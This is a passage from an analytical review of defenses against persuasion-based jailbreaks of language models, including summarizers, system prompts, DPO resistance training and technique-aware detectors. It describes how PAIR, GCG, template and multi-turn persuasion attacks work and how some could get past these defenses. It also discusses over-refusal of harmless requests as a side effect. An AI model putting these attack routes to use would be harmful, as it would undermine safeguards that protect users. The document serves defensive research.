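These intervals reflect only the chance involved in which requests were tested. The choice of judge adds more uncertainty. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reworded the same 50 requests with five persuasion techniques and tried them on three open models. The average success rate was 52.7 percent when a model judged the answers by StrongREJECT's criteria and 6.7 percent when a trained classifier did. That 46-point gap is larger than the effect of any of the seven older defenses on GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues used a GPT-4 judge in their main experiment, but for the three SmoothLLM variants they judged harmfulness by searching the answers for set keywords, so those three rows may not be comparable with the rest of their table.

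### An attacker that does not adapt

Zeng and colleagues write that they applied their defenses to the prompts from their main experiment, and they do not mention letting the attacker search again with a defense in place. According to *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents another defense that rewrites prompts, testing on fixed prompts represents an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. An attacker who knows exactly how the defense rewrites prompts could optimize against it, and *AlcaTRAz* does not claim robustness against such an attacker. Similarly, someone who knew that prompts were summarized before reaching GPT-4 might look for wording that survives summarizing.

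It is also unclear how many attempts the defended models faced. The undefended 92 percent came from up to 400 attempts per request. The table's heading mentions ten trials, which could mean that the defended models faced just as many attempts, or only that the prompts came from an experiment with ten trials. If each defended request got a single attempt with a saved prompt, an attacker who kept trying would succeed on more than 2 percent of requests.

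A later experiment makes the single-attempt reading more likely, at least for Llama 2. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 plain versions of the same 50 requests, 100 times each. For half of the requests, at least one answer passed the StrongREJECT criteria, although some of the output was incoherent or off topic. The tuned summarizer turns a persuasive prompt back into roughly such a plain request. If each request had been tried hundreds of times, the attack success rate on Llama 2 with the summarizer should have been well above 2 percent. The comparison is loose because Zeng and colleagues counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score.

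### Transfer to other attacks

Zeng and colleagues tested the three new defenses on two other attacks. In PAIR, an attacking language model keeps revising a request in response to the target model's refusals. GCG uses an automated search to find a string of gibberish that makes a model comply when appended to a request.

| Attack | Defense | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | None | 30% | 42% | 54% |
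| PAIR | System prompt | 14% | 0% | 14% |
| PAIR | Untuned summarizer | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| PAIR | Tuned summarizer | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| GCG | None | 16% | 86% | 0% |
| GCG | System prompt | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | Untuned summarizer | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| GCG | Tuned summarizer | 2% | 8% | 0% |

GCG never worked on GPT-4, even without a defense, so its zero successes under the three defenses are not evidence that any of them works. On undefended Llama 2, it worked for only eight requests. The evidence that the defenses transfer to GCG therefore comes mainly from GPT-3.5, where all three stopped most of the attacks.

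The untuned summarizer is a useful control because it was not trained on persuasive prompts. It reduced GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 to 8 percent, the same rate as the tuned version. Summarizing removes GCG's gibberish whether or not the summarizer was trained on persuasion. On GPT-4, PAIR succeeded 20 percent of the time with the untuned summarizer and 6 percent with the tuned one, a difference of seven requests that could be chance. Persuasive prompts on the same model succeeded 46 percent of the time with the untuned summarizer and 2 percent with the tuned one. Training on persuasion therefore clearly helped only against persuasive prompts, and most of the protection against the other two attacks came from summarizing itself.

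More surprisingly, the system prompt's instruction about persuasion cut GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 86 percent to zero. Zeng and colleagues take this as a hint that GCG's gibberish works as a kind of persuasive message, and that jailbreaks in general may be forms of persuasion.

There are simpler explanations. The researchers optimized the gibberish on open models and then tried it on GPT-3.5. A string found this way may depend on the text around it, so almost any new system prompt might have stopped it from working. The instruction also tells the model that it knows right from wrong, which is a general reminder to behave well. A neutral system prompt of the same length would have helped separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

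PAIR is a better test of whether a defense responds to a prompt's meaning, since its prompts are readable and often use invented scenarios or roles. These features also make it closer to persuasion. The sample that Zeng and colleagues print, for example, puts a request inside a survival story and appeals to the need to protect a community.

Zeng and colleagues' strongest evidence for transfer to another attack type comes from a test that gets less attention. They combined 77 handwritten jailbreak templates, mostly elaborate fictional setups, and automatically generated variants with 50 requests. This made 26,950 prompts for each of two Claude models, which had resisted the persuasive prompts. The templates succeeded 1,269 times on Claude 2 and 69 times on Claude 1, but never when the tuned summarizer processed the prompts first. The successes are not independent, since they share templates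 and requests, but a fall from 1,269 to zero is unlikely to be due to chance. They report no figures for the untuned summarizer on the templates, so it may have done equally well.

### The techniques in the summarizer's training data

None of these tests held out a persuasion technique. Zeng and colleagues drew the summarizer's 50 persuasive examples at random from the 230 successful prompts saved from the broad scan. They had also used those 230 prompts to train the model that wrote the test prompts, so the defense had learned from some of the same material as the attack. They describe this as simulating a defender who knows what the attacks look like. The test used different requests, so the result is good evidence that the defense transfers to new requests. Neither the preprint nor the published version reports the defended results by technique.

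A random draw of 50 would probably have missed some techniques anyway. If the 230 prompts were spread evenly over 40 techniques, 30 techniques had six prompts each and ten had five. The chance that a technique with six prompts contributed nothing to the 50 is

(180/230) × (179/229) × … × (175/225) ≈ 0.23

A technique with five prompts has a 0.29 probability of being missing. The expected number of missing techniques is therefore 30 × 0.23 + 10 × 0.29, or about ten.

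On this estimate, the summarizer's training data covered about 30 of the 40 techniques, and the test may have included some of the other ten. Only one request got through on GPT-4, so at most one successful attack could have used a technique missing from the training data. This is mild evidence for transfer between techniques, but its strength is hard to judge. Each attack ended at its first success, so the saved prompts may have come mostly from a few strong techniques, which might all have been in the training data. Even if eleven of the test prompts used missing techniques and all eleven failed, the true success rate for such prompts could be as high as 28 percent. Zeng and colleagues could have checked for transfer by sorting the test prompts by whether their technique was among the 50 examples.

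### Which appeals a summary would remove

Without such a test, we can only infer how the defenses would handle new techniques. There is good reason to expect a summarizer to cope with many of them, because it only has to find the request, not recognize the technique, and the request stays much the same whatever surrounds it. "You know this town better than anyone, so when does the library close?" and "My bus leaves in two minutes, when does the library close?" both reduce to the same question. A summarizer trained only on examples of flattery could probably handle the deadline too.

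Summarizing works if the persuasion can be separated from the request, but a false identity often can't be. For example, a user's claim to be a nurse affects what a good answer would be. The tuned summarizer is instructed to remove persuasive context but keep the original intent, so a faithful summary might well keep "for a nurse" and pass the lie to the target model along with the request.

The training data probably contained few examples of writers claiming a false identity. Zeng and colleagues had annotators read 240 prompts from the broad scan, and they found that the writer posed as a particular kind of person in 8.75 percent of them. At that rate, about four of the 50 training examples would have included a false identity.

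A summarizer that receives only the latest message can miss pressure from a commitment built up over several messages. Suppose someone has persuaded a friend to skip the first cigarette of the day and then the one after lunch, and the next message is just "And the one after dinner?" This message contains no persuasion to remove, and its request makes no sense alone. The pressure comes from the earlier messages, which are still in the conversation. The summarizer could process the whole conversation instead, but it was trained only on single prompts.

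### Later tests of the same defenses

Researchers have since tried several of these defenses on newer models and other attacks. The tests described here, which do not include the tuned summarizer, confirm that the effect of a warning in the system prompt varies widely between models. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* tested a reminder to behave responsibly against a multi-turn attack that relies on structured argument. The attack's success rate fell by 32 points on GPT-4o but by only four points, or two requests out of 50, on both DeepSeek-V3 and a Llama model. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), the instruction from Zeng and colleagues, reworded to warn against bad personas, raised refusals from about 1 percent to 48.5 percent on GPT-4o but only to 5 percent on GPT-4o-mini.

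How well a system prompt works also depends on the kind of attack. Yin and colleagues tested two versions of a safety reminder on Qwen2.5-72B. The reminder cut the success rate of jailbreaks found by random search from 83 percent to 21 or 12 percent, depending on the version, but cut that of a set of role-play jailbreaks only from 42.8 percent to 40.0 or 38.2 percent. A system prompt that stops most machine-generated strings can therefore do almost nothing against role-play, which is another reason not to treat the GCG results as evidence about persuasion.

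Yin and colleagues' result for random edits looks like the opposite of the earlier one. SmoothLLM cut the average attack success rate to 0.4 percent, but it also refused 96 percent of harmless requests. Zeng and colleagues give no usefulness scores for random edits, so their table couldn't have shown whether the defense caused refusals of harmless requests. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, which used the same defense, attack success fell by at most 12 points.

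Paraphrasing has done no better against persuasion spread over several messages. In *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (2026), paraphrasing raised the success rate of such an attack on GLM-4.7 from 70.0 to 76.8 percent.

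## Training a model to resist six kinds of appeal

System prompts and summarizers leave the model itself unchanged, but developers can also train a model on examples of persuasion so that it learns to resist. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, did this with six of the 40 techniques. Training raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 4.21 to 76.54 percent on safety questions under misleading pressure. The training data included all six techniques, so this is evidence that the resistance transfers to new questions, but not that it transfers to new techniques.

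### Three turns of pressure

Their test, DuET-PD, uses 2,246 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 1,300 test knowledge of subjects such as law and physics, and 946 concern safety. A safety question describes a problematic request and offers one safe response among harmful ones.

The model first answers each question without pressure. A simulated user then sends three messages arguing for a wrong option if the model was right, or for the right option if it was wrong. After each message the model answers the question again, and the researchers leave that answer out of the conversation history so that it doesn't influence later turns.

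Under the test's template, the user claims that a particular option is correct and then adds one of six appeals: evidence-based persuasion, logical appeal, expert endorsement, authority endorsement, positive emotional appeal or negative emotional appeal. In a seventh condition, called repetition, the user makes only the claim, so it serves as a rough matched control, although its messages are much shorter. The set includes the emotional appeals that the top-five benchmarks leave out, but no flattery, favors or deadlines.

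### Which appeals worked before training

Tan and colleagues tested two closed models from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and seven small open models, all without any defense. The table shows how often three misleading messages turned a right answer into a wrong one, averaged over both kinds of question. The figures in brackets are differences from repetition, in percentage points.

| Appeal | Closed models | Open models |
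|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 32.2% | 76.0% |
| Evidence-based persuasion | 40.9% (+8.7) | 74.0% (−2.0) |
| Logical appeal | 40.3% (+8.1) | 73.4% (−2.6) |
| Authority endorsement | 40.2% (+8.0) | 76.0% (0.0) |
| Expert endorsement | 38.3% (+6.1) | 74.6% (−1.5) |
| Negative emotional appeal | 34.7% (+2.5) | 65.9% (−10.2) |
| Positive emotional appeal | 34.1% (+1.9) | 65.8% (−10.2) |

On the closed models, appeals to logic, evidence and authority each added about 8 points to the effect of the bare claim. On the open models, no appeal added anything, and the emotional ones made the claim less effective. Tan and colleagues suggest that small models can't process complex appeals well. The open models also gave way to the bare claim so often that an argument had less room to add to its effect.

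*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that handle both images and text. Simply stating the wrong answer swayed these models 57.9 percent of the time in a single turn, compared with 45.1 percent for appeals to authority and 39.8 percent for appeals to what other people think. Under repeated pressure, appeals to what other people think became more effective than appeals to authority, so which of the two works better can depend on the length of the conversation.

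Logical appeal raised the closed models' acceptance rate by 8.1 points for false claims and 7.4 points for true corrections, so their sensitivity to argument did not make them much better at telling true claims from false ones.

Tan and colleagues attribute the weakness of emotional appeals to models putting logical consistency first. Another possible reason is that the appeals were poorly written. GPT-4o-mini wrote them, and in an automated check, 11.8 percent of its first attempts at misleading negative emotional appeals on safety questions failed to support the intended answer. The researchers replaced those failures, but some of the printed appeals are still odd. For example, one meant to promote a kind of fraud describes how devastating that fraud is for its victims.

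### How direct preference optimization works

Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example consists of a conversation so far, a better next reply and a worse one. Let p be the probability that the model in training gives to a reply and p₀ the probability that the original model gave it. DPO computes a margin

m = ln [p(better) / p₀(better)] − ln [p(worse) / p₀(worse)]

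and adjusts the model to reduce the loss

−ln σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At the start of training, p equals p₀, so the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the margin rises to ln 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the value Tan and colleagues used, the loss falls to about 0.63. A small β lets the model move far from its starting point before further increases in the margin stop reducing the loss much.

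DPO rewards any change that makes the better replies more likely relative to the worse ones, whether or not that change involves persuasion. What the model learns therefore depends on what the better replies have in common.

### Two training sets

For the first training set, called resist-only, GPT-4o-mini wrote polite refutations of the misleading messages. Each message produced two preference pairs. One ranks the refutation above Llama's original reply, and the other favors the correct option when Llama next answers the question. Each question and appeal had three messages, which gave six pairs. The set contains 24,486 of these pairs, plus 1,124 that reward the right answer without any pressure.

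The second set, called Holistic, contains all of these plus 22,722 pairs in which the user is right. In the added pairs, the better reply thanks the user and accepts the correction.

In the resist-only set, the better reply to a user's challenge is always to reject it, so a model can learn to reject every challenge without judging whether it is any good. In the balanced set, rejecting every challenge is wrong about half the time.

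Tan and colleagues also tested a system prompt that asked the model to accept correct information and be wary of information that might be wrong. The table compares the defenses on questions not used in training. "Accepted" is the share of wrong answers that the user corrected, and "misled" is the share of right answers that the user overturned. The gap is the difference between them, in points. A model that ignores everything the user says has a gap of zero, and so does one that always gives in.

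| Questions | Defense | Right before pressure | Accepted | Misled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | 37.4% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 2 |
| Knowledge | System prompt | 37.4% | 98.6% | 94.8% | 4 |
| Knowledge | Resist-only DPO | 36.5% | 14.4% | 6.6% | 8 |
| Knowledge | Balanced DPO | 37.5% | 89.4% | 73.5% | 16 |
| Safety | None | 72.0% | 71.7% | 94.2% | −23 |
| Safety | System prompt | 72.0% | 87.3% | 81.1% | 6 |
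| Safety | Resist-only DPO | 90.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1 |
| Safety | Balanced DPO | 89.0% | 70.3% | 14.0% | 56 |

Resist-only training produced a model that hardly ever changes its answers. On safety questions, it almost never changed them in response to either misleading messages or true corrections. Such a model would also resist most unfamiliar techniques because it resists almost everything, just as a model that refuses every request gets a perfect transfer ratio.

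Balanced training did much better on safety questions. On knowledge questions, the model still gave up nearly three quarters of its right answers. The system prompt made little difference on knowledge questions, and on safety questions it helped the model more with accepting corrections than with resisting false claims.

### What the rise to 76.54 percent includes

The headline figure combines two improvements. Accuracy under misleading pressure is the share of questions that the model answers correctly at first, multiplied by the share of those answers that it keeps:

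before training: 0.7203 × (1 − 0.9416) = 4.2 percent

after training: 0.8898 × (1 − 0.1398) = 76.5 percent

If training had made the model just as resistant without improving its initial accuracy, it would have reached 62 percent (0.7203 × 0.8602). So resistance alone would have produced 58 points of the 72-point gain, and the higher initial accuracy accounts for the rest.

GPT-4o answered 55.85 percent of the knowledge questions correctly at first and, by the same arithmetic, kept just under half of those answers. Tan and colleagues write in the paper's text that it keeps its correct answer in only 27.32 percent of cases, but that figure is its accuracy across all the questions.

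Llama-3.1-8B also had the most room to improve, because it was the most easily misled of the nine models on both kinds of question. Without this training, GPT-4o scored 74.55 percent on the safety measure, almost as high as the trained Llama.

The safety questions may also have allowed a shortcut. Misleading messages there always argue for a harmful option, and corrections always argue for the safe one. A model that learns to choose the safest-looking option will therefore resist misleading messages and accept corrections, however the user argues. Starting accuracy is consistent with this explanation. After training with either set, it rose by 17 or 18 points on safety questions but barely changed on knowledge questions, where no option looks safer than another. Part of the rise may come from the pairs without pressure, but Tan and colleagues report no model trained on those alone.

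For open-ended requests, the equivalent shortcut would be to refuse whenever in doubt, at the expense of harmless requests.

### A smaller dose of resist-only training

Tan and colleagues repeated the training with parts of each set, and the results make the case for balanced data less clear-cut.

| Training set | Pairs | Knowledge: accepted / misled | Safety: accepted / misled |
|---|---|---|---|
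| Resist-only, 20% | 5,404 | 92.3% / 72.1% | 64.8% / 13.6% |
| Resist-only, 40% | 10,764 | 50.2% / 24.2% | 10.4% / 2.0% |
| Balanced, 20% | 10,234 | 96.5% / 84.3% | 86.4% / 24.6% |
| Balanced, 100% | 48,332 | 89.4% / 73.5% | 70.3% / 14.0% |

A model trained on a fifth of the resist-only data did slightly better on both measures for knowledge questions than one trained on the whole balanced set. On safety questions, it was about as resistant but accepted somewhat fewer corrections. When the researchers doubled the resist-only data, acceptance of corrections on safety questions fell from 65 to 10 percent. The main advantage of balanced data seems to be that developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

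The acceptance rates for corrections on safety questions are based on few questions. Of the 472 safety questions in the test, the original model got 132 wrong before any pressure, and the fully trained balanced model got only 52 wrong. Those 52 are probably harder, so the acceptance rates of 71.7 percent before training and 70.3 percent after it aren't quite comparable.

### New questions, familiar techniques

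Tan and colleagues trained the model on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, so the results are good evidence that the defense transfers to new questions.

They describe generating training replies for each question and each persuasion technique, and the size of the data confirms that they left none out:

583 questions × 7 appeals × 6 pairs = 24,486

541 questions × 7 appeals × 6 pairs = 22,722

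The first total is the number of resistance pairs, and the second is the number of acceptance pairs. There were 1,124 training questions (583 plus 541). If the researchers had held out one appeal, the first total would have been 20,988.

The results after training are only averages over the seven conditions. The balanced model's 14.0 percent on safety questions could mean that every appeal works about one time in seven or, at the extreme, that six never work and the seventh works 98 percent of the time. An even spread is more likely, but a developer couldn't tell from these results which appeals still work after training.

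Leaving one appeal out of training and testing on it would have been easy, but it would have shown little with this template, because a model that had learned to reject the bare claim would probably also reject it with an unfamiliar appeal attached. On the small open models, the appeals had added nothing to the effect of the bare claim, so the defense had no added effect to remove. A more informative test would train a model on which persuasion clearly adds to the claim's effect, as it did on the two closed models, and then check whether the added effect of a technique left out of training also shrinks.

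The task is also quite different from a jailbreak, in which the model has to produce the harmful content itself. In DuET-PD, the question already includes the harmful option, and the model only picks a letter. A model might choose the safe letter every time and still write the harmful content when someone asks for it in a sympathetic way.

### Comparing answers and ignoring the appeal

The idea of training on both good and bad persuasion comes from Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models discuss trivia questions, taking turns to persuade with logic, emotion or credibility and to respond in an accepting or a resistant way. At each turn the models wrote several alternative replies, so the conversation branched into a tree. Every reply received a score:

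score = 1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all the replies that follow from it

A reply thus scored higher if it led to right answers later. When two alternative replies gave different answers, the researchers paired them for training, with the higher-scoring one as the better reply. They then trained three models with ordinary fine-tuning on the better replies, followed by DPO.

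In their main test of resistance, a user gave logical arguments for a false answer. Llama-3.1-70B adopted the false answer 60.8 percent of the time before this training, 22.7 percent after balanced training and 15.1 percent after resist-only training. Logic was one of the trained appeals, so this result also shows transfer to new questions rather than to a new kind of appeal. The resist-only result varied widely across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 13.6 points. Tan and colleagues give no figures from repeated runs, so small differences between their models may be due to chance.

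Another test comes closer to using a technique the model wasn't trained on. After the model answered a trivia question, the user replied, "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The challenge doesn't appeal to logic, emotion or credibility, yet it cut the untrained model's accuracy from 73.1 to 40.1 percent. After balanced training, accuracy stayed at about 73 percent. This is encouraging, but the training conversations were full of plain disagreement, so the challenge was not entirely new to the model.

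Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also studied what makes the trained model change its answer. For the 8-billion-parameter version, they correctly predicted whether the answer would change in 95.9 percent of cases, using only the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the proposed one. How confident the other side sounded had no significant effect. A model that decides this way should resist an unfamiliar appeal as well as it resists a familiar one, because the appeal matters little to the decision.

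This is the best reason to expect transfer between techniques, but it applies mainly to questions of fact. A model asked when a war ended can compare two dates. When a request is harmful, the model has no competing answers to compare, and the persuasion is usually about who is asking and why.

### Later training studies

More recent studies train models directly against jailbreaks, but they also test mostly on the kinds of attack they trained on. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to answer a request surrounded by manipulative text the same way it answers the plain request. This approach is promising for transfer because a model that learned to ignore such text in general would resist it regardless of the persuasion technique.

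*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applied this approach to 100 harmful requests, with jailbroken versions from public collections of PAIR attacks. Its test used 100 other requests in the same format, so it didn't cover any new type of attack.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) fine-tuned models to name the tactic used against them. Its training labels cover all six tactics it lists, from appeals to authority to polite framing, so none is left for a held-out test.

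In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 300 attack prompts that mixed 12 strategies, one of which was persuasion. The trained models recognized at least 96 percent of the harmful prompts in a fixed test set. The researchers then attacked them again with the same automated method, which revises its prompts until one works. Against one Granite model, the attack success rate fell from 100 to 33.7 percent when another Granite model wrote the attacks. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell only marginally, although the attacker needed two to four times as many queries. A model can therefore score well on fixed prompts and still have little protection against an attacker that adapts, even when both use strategies it was trained on.

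### Why safety training may miss a new appeal

Without tests on held-out techniques, we can get some guidance from research on what safety training changes inside a model. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained small models on an artificial language in which each input combines an operation with the thing it applies to. Some combinations counted as unsafe, as "design a bomb" would in English but "design a bicycle" would not. They then used DPO or one of two other methods to teach the models to refuse the unsafe combinations.

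Training changes a layer's weights from W to W + ΔW. For an input x, the layer now computes

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

Jain and colleagues found that ΔWx was large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. The added term moved unsafe inputs into their own cluster, and the model refused them. Successful jailbreaks had internal representations similar to those of safe inputs, so ΔWx stayed small for them too, and the layer processed them almost as if the model had received no safety training. Models trained with DPO resisted jailbreaks better than those given ordinary supervised training, but the jailbreaks still succeeded between 31.5 and 97.2 percent of the time, depending on their type.

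The jailbreak experiments used the artificial language, though the researchers found similar clusters of safe and unsafe instructions in Llama-2 and Llama-3. They analyzed only successful attacks, none of which used a persuasion technique.

If persuasion works the same way, then training on logical appeals would teach a model to refuse harmful requests that come with arguments. This training would protect against emotional appeals only if the model represents them similarly to logical ones. Models probably represent expert endorsement and authority endorsement similarly, but may not do so for a sob story and a statistic. Researchers could check this by measuring how far prompts that use a held-out technique lie from the safe and unsafe clusters, before and after training on other techniques.

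When Jain and colleagues moved the weights further in the direction of ΔW than supervised training had, the model became more robust to jailbreaks and still handled safe inputs well. Strengthening what a model has already learned may therefore give some protection against attacks that were not in its training data.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) still gives a reason to expect gaps in protection. It studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter users, and found that different kinds of social pressure act through different pathways inside the model. Flattery mostly activated one set of directions, while pressure to agree with a group activated others. If the same is true when these pressures accompany harmful requests, training a model to resist flattery could leave the effect of group pressure largely intact.

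## Warnings and detectors that name the persuasion technique

Training a model to resist persuasion requires access to its weights. An easier defense is to describe manipulation to the model itself or to a second model that screens its conversations. The description can name specific techniques or give only a general warning, as the "not easily persuaded" system prompt does.

A list of persuasion techniques could make a model more or less resistant to techniques that aren't on it. The list might narrow the model's attention, so that it watches for flattery and false deadlines but overlooks a sad story. Or the examples might teach the model to be wary of pressure in general, including unlisted appeals.

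Only one of the three relevant studies, on jailbreak detection, involves harmful requests. Another measures how often arguments make models give up correct answers, and the third measures how much persuasion raises the scores models give to wrong math solutions. A model could do well on both of those tests and still comply with a harmful request.

### A detector with a list of techniques

For their study of jailbreak detection, Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and 185 of the attacks succeeded. The researchers labeled the techniques in each conversation by hand. Attacks succeeded in 14.4 percent of the 250 conversations that used persuasion and in 6.4 percent of those that used no technique. Most conversations mixed several techniques, so persuasion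 may not account for the whole difference.

The persuasion part of their taxonomy has five groups of appeals, from logic and evidence to coercion, and a sixth category for plain insistence, in which the user repeats an instruction until the model gives in. It also covers the false claim that the model has already helped with the same request.

GPT-5, acting as the detector, read the user's messages from 91 successful jailbreaks and either named a jailbreak technique or answered "benign." It detected 71 jailbreaks (78.0 percent) when its prompt included the taxonomy and 60 (65.9 percent) when it did not. It caught 13 only with the taxonomy and two only without it. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time, so the gain is probably real.

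The gain was largest, at 29.4 percent, for attempts to make the model state falsehoods, and minimal for requests involving non-physical harm. Giarrusso and colleagues do not break down the detector's results by persuasion technique, so the taxonomy might have helped with appeals to authority but not with appeals to urgency.

GPT-5 was much worse at identifying which techniques an attacker had used. In a separate experiment, it read each conversation up to the model's final reply and had to name the techniques likely to work. On average, it found 22 percent of the labeled families without the taxonomy and 26 percent with it. For the narrower categories, such as urgency and scarcity, the figures were 14 and 20 percent.

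The taxonomy therefore added 12 points to detection but only four to naming the right family, even though the names were in the prompt. Perhaps a long list of techniques makes GPT-5 more likely to flag any appeal, including those not on the list, which would help the defense transfer. But the comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different material and instructions.

Neither experiment tested an unlisted technique. Giarrusso and colleagues refined the taxonomy using the same conversations from which they later drew the test cases, so the list suited the test unusually well. The data are too sparse to delete one category from the prompt and check whether GPT-5 still catches attacks that use it. Persuasion appears in 36 of the 185 successful attacks. If the share is the same among the 91 test cases, about 18 of them involve persuasion, or about three for each of the six categories.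 Most of those would also contain other techniques, so GPT-5 could catch them without recognizing the persuasion.

### False alarms

All 91 test cases were jailbreaks, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. A detector that labeled every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100 percent. If the taxonomy makes GPT-5 more likely to flag conversations in general, the gain from 65.9 to 78.0 percent may come with an unknown number of additional false alarms.

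Giarrusso and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less than missed attacks, because a false alarm only blocks a harmless prompt. That is reasonable for a single conversation, but harmless conversations greatly outnumber jailbreaks. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 conversations are jailbreaks, and that adding the taxonomy raises the false alarm rate from 1 to 2 percent. Both figures are invented. Using the detection rates from the experiment, the detector would catch 78 jailbreaks instead of 66, and it would flag 1,998 harmless conversations instead of 999. The share of flagged conversations that are really jailbreaks is

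precision = caught jailbreaks / (caught jailbreaks + false alarms)

which would fall from 6.2 to 3.8 percent. A developer might accept this if a flag only triggers a closer check, but probably not if it blocks the user.

Persuasion is especially likely to cause false alarms because it is so common in ordinary conversation. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found that logical appeal and evidence-based persuasion were the most common techniques in language models' everyday replies. In conversations about mental health, the models used more emotional appeals and encouragement. The study also cautions that a message can contain a technique without being noticeably persuasive. Although the study examined messages from models, users also give reasons and describe their feelings when they ask for ordinary help.

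A detector can't treat a persuasion technique as proof of an attack, because harmless requests can use persuasion too. Having the detector also check what the user is asking for might reduce false alarms, but developers would need to test it on persuasive harmless requests to find out.

### A general warning about bad arguments

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Disagreements in Reasoning*, tested a warning that names no persuasion technique. They had Llama-3-8B argue for a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, then counted how often other models switched to that answer after starting with the right one. A warned model has to list any misleading, incorrect or irrelevant statements in the argument, explain why they should not affect its reasoning, and then answer from its own knowledge.

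Zhao and colleagues report a clear drop in persuasion across several models, including some that had been easy to persuade. They chart the drop for each model but give no average.

The warning may not explain the whole improvement, because models given the warning also wrote out an evaluation before answering, which may have helped by itself. Without the warning, they had to reply with only a single letter. In the same study, turning on a model's built-in reasoning mode reduced persuasion by an average of 7.8 percent, or 29.7 percent when the persuader also shared its own reasoning. In models without such a mode, an instruction to think step by step slightly reduced persuasion. To isolate the effect of the warning, the researchers would need a control prompt that requires an equally long evaluation but doesn't mention misleading statements.

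Another weakness is that the right answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D, so any change that made a model favor A would look like resistance.

Other experiments in the study suggest that a list of social-science techniques could miss some important influences. When one model argued for a wrong answer without showing its reasoning, it persuaded Qwen2.5-7B 46.3 percent of the time. Including the reasoning raised this to 65.8 percent. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length still gave 62.3 percent, and replacing it with repetitions of the conclusion gave 70.9 percent. A detector that looked for the 40 techniques would find nothing in the filler, although the filler made the message more persuasive. The taxonomy from Giarrusso and colleagues does include repetition and overlong prompts, though it classifies overlong prompts as overload rather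 than persuasion.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the warning might get around it. *When collaboration fails* (2026) studied persuasion among groups of models and found that simple prompt-based defenses did not reliably stop misleading arguments. Adding more models or more rounds of debate did not reliably stop them either.

### What a warning does to sound arguments

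A warning can also make a model reject good arguments. Zhao and colleagues could not measure this because they used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, but they note that their warning can suppress useful changes of mind. Its wording makes this likely, because the model has to look for flaws in the other side's statements but not for anything it might have missed itself.

Whether the warning is worthwhile depends partly on how often the model is right to begin with. Let a be the share of questions it first answers correctly, m the share of right answers that misleading arguments overturn, and c the share of wrong answers that sound arguments correct. If every answer meets an opposing argument, then

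final accuracy = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning lowers m from 40 to 20 percent and c from 70 to 40 percent. A model that starts with 80 percent of its answers right gains 16 percentage points by resisting better and loses 6 by missing corrections. A model that starts at 50 percent gains 10 points and loses 15, so the same warning makes it less accurate.

Warning a model about a persuasion technique could substantially reduce its acceptance of true claims that use the technique, if the model responds more to the type of appeal than to the truth of the claim. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, adding evidence made two OpenAI models more likely to accept true and false claims by similar amounts, so a warning that only made them distrust evidence would reduce both increases.

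A warning can also be two-sided. Tan and colleagues tested a system prompt of this kind, and it improved both acceptance of corrections and resistance to misleading persuasion, at least on safety questions.

Refusing harmful requests is different, because developers don't want even a good argument to change the model's decision. The equivalent drawback of a jailbreak defense is that the model may refuse harmless requests that come with good reasons, which none of these experiments on belief measured.

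### Seven appeals aimed at a grader

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report results for individual appeals. They had GPT-4o write math solutions with deliberate errors and asked 14 models to score them from 0 to 5. They then added a persuasive message to each solution and had the models score it again. The math was the same, so a fair grader would have no reason to raise the score.

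The table covers the four graders in the paper's main results (two Qwen 2.5 models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). Each grader scored solutions from six sets of math questions, which makes 24 cases per appeal. Hwang and colleagues average the change only over cases in which the score rose, which makes every appeal look effective. The averages here include all cases.

| Appeal | Content of the added message | Cases with a higher score | Average change, four graders | Average change, GPT-4o |
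|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The grader has approved similar work before | 22 of 24 | +3.2% | +1.7% |
| Reciprocity | The writer took care and hopes for fairness in return | 23 of 24 | +2.2% | +1.6% |
| Identity | The solution suits a model built for logic | 20 of 24 | +1.8% | 0.0% |
| Authority | A math expert has checked the solution | 18 of 24 | +1.5% | −1.0% |
| Flattery | The grader has great insight | 16 of 24 | +0.4% | −1.1% |
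| Majority | 93 percent of people agree | 11 of 24 | −0.7% | −4.5% |
| Pity | The writer worked hard despite difficulties | 7 of 24 | −1.0% | −1.8% |

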